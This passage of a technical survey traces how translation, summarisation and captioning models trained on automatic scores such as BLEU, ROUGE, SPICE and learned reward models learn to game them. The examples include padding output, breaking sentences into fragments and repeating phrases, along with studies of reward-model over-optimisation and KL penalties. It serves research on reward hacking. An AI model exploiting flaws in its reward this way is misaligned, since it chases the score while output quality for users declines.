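The middle column shows the partial remedy for exposure bias described earlier, in which the model reads some of its own predictions during training. It uses no similarity score, yet on translation it produced about 80% of MIXER's gain. Much of that gain may therefore come from training on the model's own output rather than from the reward. On headlines the remedy lowered the score, so the reward seems to have mattered more there.

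Ranzato and colleagues also tried a method without sampling, which feeds the model a weighted blend of its most likely words at each step. It did worse than cross-entropy training on headlines and captions and made almost no difference to translation.

MIXER's lead over the cross-entropy model in translation is roughly half as large with beam search as with greedy decoding. Bahdanau and colleagues estimated from a published graph that beam search raised the cross-entropy model to at most 20.3 BLEU and MIXER to at most 21.9. MIXER's practical advantage was speed, because on two of the three tasks its greedy output beat the other methods even when they used beam search, which takes about ten times as long when it tracks ten partial texts.

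Ranzato and colleagues published sample headlines but no human ratings, and the samples vary in quality. For an article that began "greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical extra measures", MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which turns a warning into a statement of fact.

### Training on one score and testing on another

The headline experiment also gave an early sign that a model can improve on the score it trains on while getting worse on a similar one. Ranzato and colleagues trained one version of MIXER on ROUGE-2 and another on BLEU, then tested each on both scores.

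| Headline model | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |
| MIXER trained on BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |

Training on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2, although it raised ROUGE-2 less than training on ROUGE-2 did. Training on ROUGE-2 reduced BLEU to well below its level after cross-entropy training. A likely reason is that the model padded its outputs, which lowers BLEU but not ROUGE-2. The references averaged about 10 words and the limit was 15, so there was room for padding. Ranzato and colleagues did not report output lengths, so this is a guess.

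Shen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they used minimum risk training for Chinese–English translation. They tried three rewards, based on BLEU, NIST (a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight) and TER (translation edit rate). TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better.

| Chinese–English model | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
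| Cross-entropy only | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| Trained on BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| Trained on TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| Trained on NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

BLEU was the safest of these rewards. Training on TER improved TER but badly damaged NIST, while training on BLEU improved every score and improved TER more than training on TER did. Shen and colleagues suggested that this mismatch arose because they trained on scores for single sentences but tested on scores for the whole test set.

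Training on one score can lower another, even when both are versions of the same metric. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott and colleagues trained a much stronger headline-generation model on ROUGE-1. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 36.5 to 37.0, while its ROUGE-2 fell from 18.1 to 17.6.

### Google's reward and mixed objective

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described a much larger network, with eight layers for processing the source sentence and eight for producing the translation. Its English–French version was trained on 36 million sentence pairs. At the time, Google Translate still ran on a phrase-based system, an older statistical design that translates short sequences of words and joins them together.

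Instead of BLEU, Wu, Schuster and colleagues used GLEU, mentioned above, as the reward for each sentence. It pools all runs of one to four tokens. If $m$ of them match, and the output and the reference contain $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ of them in total, then

$$\mathrm{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n_{\text{out}}}, \frac{m}{n_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

The first fraction is precision and the second is recall. For the reference "the cat sat on the mat", which has 18 such runs, the two-word output "the cat" has perfect precision but a recall of 3/18, so it scores 0.17. Padding an output lowers its precision instead. Because the counts are pooled, the paraphrase "the cat is on the mat", which scores 0 on unsmoothed BLEU, has 9 matches and a GLEU of 0.50. Like BLEU, however, GLEU does not measure meaning, and "the cat sat on the hat" scores 0.78.

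Training had two phases. In the first, the network trained with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, which for English–French took about six days on 96 graphics processors. The second phase maximised a mixture,

$$O = 0.017 \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i^*) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\mathrm{GLEU}(y, y_i^*)\right],$$

where $y_i^*$ is the reference for source sentence $i$. The first sum is the cross-entropy objective and the second is the expected reward. As a baseline, Wu, Schuster and colleagues subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence.

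Even with a weight of only 0.017, the cross-entropy term is similar in size to the GLEU term. If a reference has 25 tokens and the model typically gives each one a probability of 0.3, the log-probability of the whole reference is about −30, and 0.017 times that is about −0.5. GLEU lies between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy therefore continued to train the network towards the references throughout the second phase, which for English–French lasted about three days and 400,000 updates.

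### BLEU rose and the ratings did not

The table gives BLEU scores on the public test sets. Each single-model score is an average over eight separately trained networks, and each ensemble combines the predictions of eight networks.

| System | After cross-entropy | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
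| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |

English–French gained almost a full BLEU point. English–German gained about 0.4 on the development set, which Google used to decide when to stop training, but did not improve on the test set.

Better decoding provided some of the second phase's improvement without further training. Google had adjusted its beam search to stop favouring short translations and to penalise those that left parts of the source untranslated. Without these adjustments, the second phase raised English–French BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. With the best settings for each model, it raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, about half the gain.

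Wu, Schuster and colleagues then asked people who knew English and French to score four French translations of each of 500 English sentences. The scores ran from 0, for complete nonsense, to 6, for a perfect translation.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Google ensemble, after cross-entropy | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Google ensemble, after the second phase | 41.16 | 4.44 |
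| Human reference | | 4.82 |

The second phase barely changed the rating, even though it was still below that of the human translations. Wu, Schuster and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

A rough calculation can indicate whether the sample was large enough to detect a gain in ratings. The first neural ensemble scored 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based system, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added about 0.14. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. If the difference between the two ensembles' ratings had a standard deviation of one point across sentences, 500 sentences would fix the average difference to within about 0.09, which is enough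 to rule out a gain of 0.14. But the rate of 0.18 is uncertain because it comes from comparing two very different kinds of system. The sample could also easily have missed a real gain of 0.05.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) helps interpret the size of the BLEU gain. It compared automatic scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.78 BLEU, people preferred the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time. At a difference of 1.06 BLEU, they preferred it about 65% of the time. When one system was an improved version of the other, as in Google's case, a 2-point difference predicted the human preference about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems.

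So a gain of 0.81 BLEU was weak evidence of better translation even before the human evaluation. This gives Google's second explanation some support but doesn't distinguish it from the third. Human ratings may not match a small BLEU difference because people can't perceive the improvement or because there is none. Training on the score makes it more likely that there is none, since it rewards translations that BLEU wrongly scores highly as well as good ones. GLEU counts the same kind of matches as BLEU and shares most of its errors.

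In the human comparison by Shen and colleagues, two evaluators clearly preferred the model trained on BLEU, so people can notice the benefit of such training. Their gains on Chinese–English test sets were much larger, up to 7.2 points, and their starting model made cruder mistakes. In one example, it turned "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants" into "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the model trained on BLEU included the senate and both assistants. BLEU detects errors of this kind well. A stronger model makes fewer of them, so more of its remaining BLEU gain may come from matching the reference's choice of words, which readers have little reason to care about. This would explain why the two studies' results differ, though neither study tested it.

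Wu, Schuster and colleagues wrote that their results cast doubt on whether the second phase improved real translation quality, so they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data. The system's best-known result, about 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system, therefore came from cross-entropy training alone.

### Smaller gains from stronger models

Several groups later tried better models on MIXER's German–English task. Their data preparation and test sets varied a little, so the BLEU scores are easier to compare within a row than between rows.

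| Study and method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, MIXER, greedy decoding | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, REINFORCE, greedy decoding | 19.33 | 20.92 | +1.59 |
| Same, beam search | 21.46 | 21.35 | −0.11 |
| Edunov and colleagues, minimum risk, small model, beam search | 23.93 | 26.68 | +2.75 |
| Edunov and colleagues, minimum risk, strong model | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
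| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, policy gradient, greedy decoding | 33.49 | 33.84 | +0.35 |
| Same, beam search | 34.12 | 34.24 | +0.12 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, minimum risk, beam search | 34.12 | 34.68 | +0.56 |

Edunov and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on MIXER, provide the clearest comparison because they applied similar training to both a weak and a strong model. The weak model gained more than four times as much as the strong one. Their second phase was short, lasting 10 to 20 epochs after 200 epochs of cross-entropy training. On a much larger English–French dataset, it lasted a single epoch and added 0.37 BLEU to one model and 0.2 to a better one.

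Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether any gain would remain with Transformers, which had by then overtaken recurrent networks in translation. They ran each setting at least five times and averaged the BLEU scores.

| Language pair | Cross-entropy | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with some cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.02 | 27.23 | 27.48 |
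| English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.47 | 34.63 |
| Chinese–English | 24.29 | 24.72 | 25.04 |

The gains remained, at 0.46 to 0.75 points in the best setting, which weighted cross-entropy at 0.3 and the reward at 0.7. REINFORCE alone gained only about half to two-thirds as much.

Adding training data raised BLEU more than training on the score did. Wu, Tian and colleagues added millions of sentences that existed only in Chinese or only in English, and used translation models to supply the missing half of each pair. Cross-entropy training on the enlarged dataset raised Chinese–English BLEU from 24.29 to 26.13, and a score-based phase then added another 0.6 points, reaching 26.73. This was the best published result for the task at the time, but the paper reported only BLEU. Judging by Google's experience, a gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement.

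### Noise and a flawed target after pretraining

Pretraining lets the model find some reward, but it doesn't remove the noise in the gradient, and researchers disagreed about how much noise was left. Google averaged 15 samples for its baseline. Wu, Tian and colleagues learned a baseline by training a small network to predict the reward, as Ranzato and colleagues had done with a linear regression, and found that it made no difference. Chinese–English translation scored 24.73 with it and 24.72 without. They suspected that a pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few similar translations, so one sample represents the rest well enough.

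A model with its probability this concentrated produces nearly the same translation every time, so it has little chance of finding a better one. Bahdanau and colleagues saw the probabilities in their network drift towards certainty during score-based training, until the gradient vanished. Adding some cross-entropy to the loss helped. In experiments by Edunov and colleagues, minimum risk training added 0.33 BLEU after ordinary cross-entropy pretraining and 0.64 after pretraining with label smoothing, a form of cross-entropy training that discourages extreme confidence in any one word.

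The two groups that compared ways of producing candidates reached opposite conclusions. Wu, Tian and colleagues gained 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU by using random samples instead of beam search output, and argued that variety matters more than accuracy. Edunov and colleagues found beam search better for every number of candidates they tried. The disagreement may be due to their training methods, since Wu's group used REINFORCE, which updates on one output at a time, and Edunov's used minimum risk training, which compares a whole set.

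Even a pretrained model can become unstable if the candidate set is badly chosen. Shen and colleagues always included the reference in the set. When Edunov and colleagues did the same, their model learned to give low probability to almost everything, with the reference slightly more probable than the rest. Minimum risk training allows this because its loss depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities. The candidates the model generated then became useless, so Edunov and colleagues left the reference out.

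Some of the noise may have helped. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that REINFORCE improved BLEU on held-out sentences while progress on the training sentences slowed or reversed. If the gain came simply from learning to earn more reward, BLEU on the training sentences should have risen too. They attributed the gain to sampling, which exposes the model to more varied text and so keeps it from memorising a small dataset. This fits the MIXER result in which feeding a model its own predictions during training, without any reward, produced most of the improvement in translation.

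None of these measures corrects a flawed score. More samples and a better baseline both give a less noisy estimate of the gradient of GLEU, but following that gradient still leads towards translations that match the reference's wording.

Google's later work kept the two phases but changed the reward. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) first trained a family of language models on example translations, then ran reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. Two learned metrics, MetricX and AutoMQM, scored each translation against its source without a reference. Another model marked phrases that a native speaker would not have written. Only chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, still compared the output with a reference. AutoMQM and the naturalness model also scored individual stretches of text, so a single bad phrase no longer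 lowered the reward for every word in the sentence equally.

This time, professional translators mostly agreed with the metrics. They marked errors in ten language pairs, and the largest TranslateGemma model made fewer or less serious errors than the original model in seven of them. The two pairs with German as the target stayed about the same. Japanese–English got worse, with the error score rising from 11.6 to 13.4, because the new model mistranslated more names. The comparison covers both phases, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

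## Summaries and captions trained on their own metrics, 2016 to 2020

When Google trained its translator on GLEU, raters saw no improvement. Training on a single metric sometimes had worse results for summaries and image captions, with models scoring higher but producing plainly broken text. Two groups noticed this and found partial remedies. OpenAI then studied how far one can optimise a score before people start to like the output less.

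### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) trained recurrent networks to summarise news stories. Their main dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, has about 287,000 training articles. Its reference summaries average 53 tokens, about five times the length of the headlines in the MIXER experiments. They first trained a model with cross-entropy, then continued training the best version with ROUGE-L as the reward.

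They used the self-critical method described earlier, which compares a sampled summary $y^s$ with the model's own greedy summary $\hat{y}$:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \left(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\right) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}).$$

Paulus and colleagues suspected that minimising this loss could raise ROUGE without making the summaries more readable, so they also tried a mixture with the cross-entropy loss:

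$$L_{\text{mixed}} = 0.9984\, L_{\text{RL}} + 0.0016\, L_{\text{CE}}.$$

They reasoned that ROUGE only counts overlapping words, whereas cross-entropy training teaches a model which word tends to come next, which is closer to readability. The cross-entropy term can still matter at a weight of 0.0016 because it always pulls towards the same reference, while the reward term pushes in a different direction with each sample, so much of its effect cancels out. In a single update, if a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05 on a ROUGE scale of 0 to 1, its tokens count about 30 times as much as those of the reference.

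For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores produced by far the least readable summaries. They were also less relevant, although overlap with a reference might seem to measure relevance fairly well.

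One of the test articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained model's summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the cross-entropy model's. The higher-scoring summary opens with two sound sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The fragments share many words with a reference sentence saying that Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" his team-mate. Because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, breaking a sentence into pieces lowers the score only slightly. The fragments also attribute Hamilton's results to Button.

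Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly, which fits the guess that MIXER padded its headlines when trained on ROUGE-2.

The mixed loss kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and earned the highest ratings. Its lead over cross-entropy training is about 0.3 points on each scale and could be chance, since the paper gives no margins of error. The 2.6-point drop in readability from training on ROUGE alone is much less likely to be chance. On New York Times articles the mixed loss kept almost all of the ROUGE gain, but nobody rated those summaries. Mixing may have improved grammar more than accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article has complete sentences, but one wrongly describes Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

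### Captions trained on SPICE

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, looked for a better reward for image captions. On the standard metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, the systems that won a 2015 captioning competition had outscored human-written captions, even though the human captions were much better. Human captions scored highest on a new metric called SPICE, which also had the strongest correlation with human ratings, the usual test of a proxy.

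SPICE parses the reference captions into a scene graph, which records objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as a truck, its red color and its position on a street. It does the same with the generated caption and compares the two graphs. Grammar affects the score only through its effect on the parse.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues pretrained a captioning model with cross-entropy and then trained it with a policy gradient. They judged each word by the average score of several completions, the remedy described earlier, which made training much steadier. They had to run MIXER ten times with different settings to get its best result, while results varied little between runs of their own method. Their method took about twice as long to train as cross-entropy.

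Stable optimisation did not help when the reward was SPICE alone. The model described a fire engine as a double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus on" and so on. All four SPICE-trained captions in the paper's table of examples are exactly 30 words long, the limit at which the program cut captions off. A repeated phrase adds nothing new to the graph, so it probably doesn't lower the score, and each further phrase is another chance to match something in the references.

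Liu, Zhu and colleagues drew two requirements for a metric from this. It should give high scores to captions that people like, and people should like the captions it scores highly. SPICE met only the first requirement. Correlation studies can easily miss a failure to meet the second, because existing systems don't write captions like the one about the bus.

To fix this, they added CIDEr to SPICE and called the equally weighted sum SPIDEr. CIDEr is a captioning metric that compares runs of one to four words and gives more weight to rarer ones. Endless repetition doesn't lower a caption's SPICE score, but it lowers the CIDEr score because the reference captions contain no such phrases. The model trained on SPIDEr captioned the same photograph "a red fire truck is on a city street".

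Three raters then judged the captions for each of 492 photographs. They found 38% of the cross-entropy model's captions acceptable, compared with 87% of human-written captions in a separate check. SPIDEr training did significantly better than cross-entropy. It also beat training on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR (another word-matching metric) by 4 percentage points, even though the model trained on that sum scored higher on all four. The raters didn't judge captions from models trained only on SPICE or only on CIDEr. The evidence against training only on SPICE is therefore limited to sample captions and poor scores on the other metrics. Without ratings for a model trained only on CIDEr, it is unclear how much SPICE contributed to the better captions.

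Paulus and colleagues kept a flawed reward but held the model near the reference summaries, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues made the reward harder to game by combining SPICE and CIDEr. Those two metrics work well together because they measure very different things, whereas BLEU and ROUGE both count shared words.

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) lists mixed losses and hand-built extra rewards among the common responses at the time to gaming of the score. He adds that metrics based on meaning later reduced the problem significantly, although training on learned metrics has also made translation models collapse.

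### Selecting summaries by ROUGE and by a reward model

Neither experiment shows how much optimisation it takes before the output gets worse. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) using best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ candidate texts, a program scores them all, and the highest scorer becomes the output. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. The method needs no training, so the instability of policy gradient training cannot affect the results.

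For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues took up to 2,048 summaries generated by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with cross-entropy. They selected the best one either by ROUGE or by a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. People then compared the selected summaries with the human-written references.

With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster. This may be partly because a summary with a perfect ROUGE score would essentially repeat the reference, and so would win only about half of its comparisons with it. A reward model does not use the reference, so it can favour a summary that is better than the reference.

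ROUGE was also a weak guide before any selection. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often various measures scored the summary a rater preferred above another by the same model. Random guessing would match the rater's choice 50% of the time.

| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, cross-entropy | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
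| 6.7 billion parameters, cross-entropy | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained on a reward model | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On summaries from the larger cross-entropy model, ROUGE predicted raters' preferences no better than always choosing the longer summary, and on summaries from the model trained on human preferences, it did no better than chance. That model had never been trained on ROUGE, so gaming the score can't explain the result. Its summaries had changed enough that the weak agreement between ROUGE and the raters disappeared. Raters also agreed less with one another on these summaries, which suggests that the pairs were harder to tell apart.

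Reward models can be over-optimised too. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers on an early reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that clips its updates as GRPO does. The summaries improved under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. One heavily optimised model summarised a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Four of the eight published samples from this model contain the phrase "stubbornly postponees", including one about a landlord and one about an employee. The samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

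### Measuring the distance from the starting model

To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers use the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection it has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

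$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula is exact when no two outputs tie. With ties or repeated outputs, it is an upper bound, sometimes a loose one. For $n = 8$ it gives 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The four-output model used earlier moves only 0.18 nats under best-of-8 selection, because most of its samples are A or B, which tie.

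In best-of-$n$ sampling, divergence from the starting model grows only logarithmically with $n$. Going from 8 candidates to 2,048 raises it from 1.2 to 6.6 nats, so human preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries had peaked within 6.6 nats of the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO needed a greater divergence to reach the same average reward and similar quality ratings, so divergences aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

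### Curves for over-optimisation

Plotting quality against divergence in detail would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a text generator against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

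With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, here PPO, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. Beyond the peak, the whole gain is gone at twice that distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times that distance for RL.

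With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats and about 200 billion candidates, more than anyone would generate. PPO can go much further because its divergence, if unrestrained, grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats. They trust the RL formula less near the starting point, because its slope is infinite there. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked at a higher level and a greater divergence. They compared only two sizes of text generator. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

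Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the decline, since it only makes the gain in quality smaller, as in the earlier example of selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help.

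The gold model is the main weakness of this design. The curves don't show where its scores differ from human judgments, and it shares an architecture with the proxies, so it may make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues also studied reward models rather than similarity scores, though Gehrmann argues that the two do the same job, since both take a generated text and return a number meant to match human judgment. The ROUGE experiment shows the same rise and fall, but that doesn't establish that ROUGE follows the same formula.

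Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ shape, so the exact form remains uncertain. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

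Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human data. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ human comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

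$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Moving further from the starting model helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit on the gain slowly, and doubling that limit means going from roughly a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. In the paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Collecting more comparisons cannot improve ROUGE or BLEU, because neither is trained on ratings.

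### Where a KL penalty can fail

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation had much the same effect as stopping training early. The model settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised model at the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the proxy's error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL allowance, however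 small, some model meets both. If quality is light-tailed, its average stays close to the starting model's.

Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. If training raises that to once in a thousand outputs and leaves the rest unchanged, the average reward rises by more than 10, but the divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs instead would raise the average by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-t}$, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all outputs are the same as before, so people would see no improvement to match the increase in reward.

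The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them. More encouragingly, they also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises average quality without limit.

They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

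Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the independence assumption fails, because the outputs that a proxy overrates tend to be bad. The ROUGE-trained summaries fit this explanation, because chopping sentences into fragments that match the reference both raises the score and makes the text worse.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity are all bounded, so no single output can earn an enormous reward. For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality also implies that a model at divergence $K$ from its starting point can differ from it in average score by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. The same limit applies to true quality measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.02 nats, neither can change by more than 0.1. From 2 nats onwards, the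 limit is 1 or more and rules nothing out. Stiennon and colleagues' best summariser ended up 14 nats from its starting point, and the one that wrote about the gymnast ended up about 250 nats away.

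## Training translators on semantic similarity: SimiLe, 2019

A reward that counts shared words, such as BLEU, scores a good synonym the same as a wrong word. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) replaced BLEU with SimiLe, a reward that compares sentence embeddings. They trained models to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English, and asked human translators to rate the results.

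### Partial credit and ties

Wieting and colleagues mainly criticize BLEU for giving no partial credit. If the reference is "the physician arrived late" and the model writes "the table arrived late", changing "table" to "doctor" would correct the meaning but leave BLEU unchanged, because neither word is in the reference. Training on BLEU therefore doesn't favor "doctor" over "table", although "doctor" is a good translation and a step towards "physician".

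They also argue that BLEU gives many different candidates the same score, which leaves the model little to learn from. An embedding score rarely produces ties and can rank "doctor" above "table". This argument is about ease of training, so BLEU could be a poor training reward but still a reasonable way to compare finished systems.

### An embedding score trained on paraphrases

The core of SimiLe is a similarity score called SIM. It splits a sentence into words and pieces of words, looks up a list of 300 numbers for each piece, and averages the lists. The score for two sentences is the cosine between their averages.

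The numbers come from training on paraphrases. In *ParaNMT-50M*, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) had built a collection of more than 50 million paraphrase pairs from a corpus of Czech sentences with human English translations, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated the Czech sentences into English and paired each result with the human translation. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good".

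Some pairs are poor matches, often because the wrong sentences were aligned in the original corpus. Wieting and colleagues kept 16.77 million pairs that scored as similar under an earlier embedding model but shared few three-word sequences. This selects for sentences with the same meaning but different wording, which BLEU handles badly.

For a paraphrase pair $s$ and $s'$, an embedding function $g$ and an unrelated sentence $t$, training minimises

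$$\ell(s, s') = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \cos(g(s), g(s')) + \cos(g(s), g(t))\right).$$

The loss is zero when the paraphrase's cosine with $s$ exceeds $t$'s by at least $\delta$, which Wieting and Gimpel set to 0.4. If the paraphrase has a cosine of 0.8 with $s$ and the unrelated sentence $t$ has 0.5, the loss is 0.1, and training widens the gap. A randomly chosen $t$ would usually be too easy to tell apart from $s$, so the program uses the sentence most similar to $s$ from a large pool.

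SIM matched human judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing much better than BLEU did. On a 2016 test set, its correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.61 for BLEU. Its advantage was smaller on human ratings of translation quality, where SIM's correlation was 0.58 to BLEU's 0.54 on 2015 data and 0.53 to 0.50 on 2016 data. METEOR did slightly better than SIM on both translation sets, though it was far worse at judging similarity of meaning. Wieting and colleagues concluded that fluency is the main thing SIM misses.

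This is unsurprising because the formula uses an average, which doesn't depend on word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so SIM gives them a perfect similarity of 1.

### The length penalty

In early experiments with SIM alone as the reward, nothing stopped the model from writing long sentences, often with repeated words. SIM averages the embeddings in a sentence, so writing a correct translation twice in a row doesn't change the average or the score.

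Wieting and colleagues first reversed BLEU's brevity penalty so that it applied only to outputs longer than the reference. The model then favoured short sentences. They finally penalised any difference in length. For a reference of length $|r|$ and an output of length $|h|$, the penalty and the full reward are

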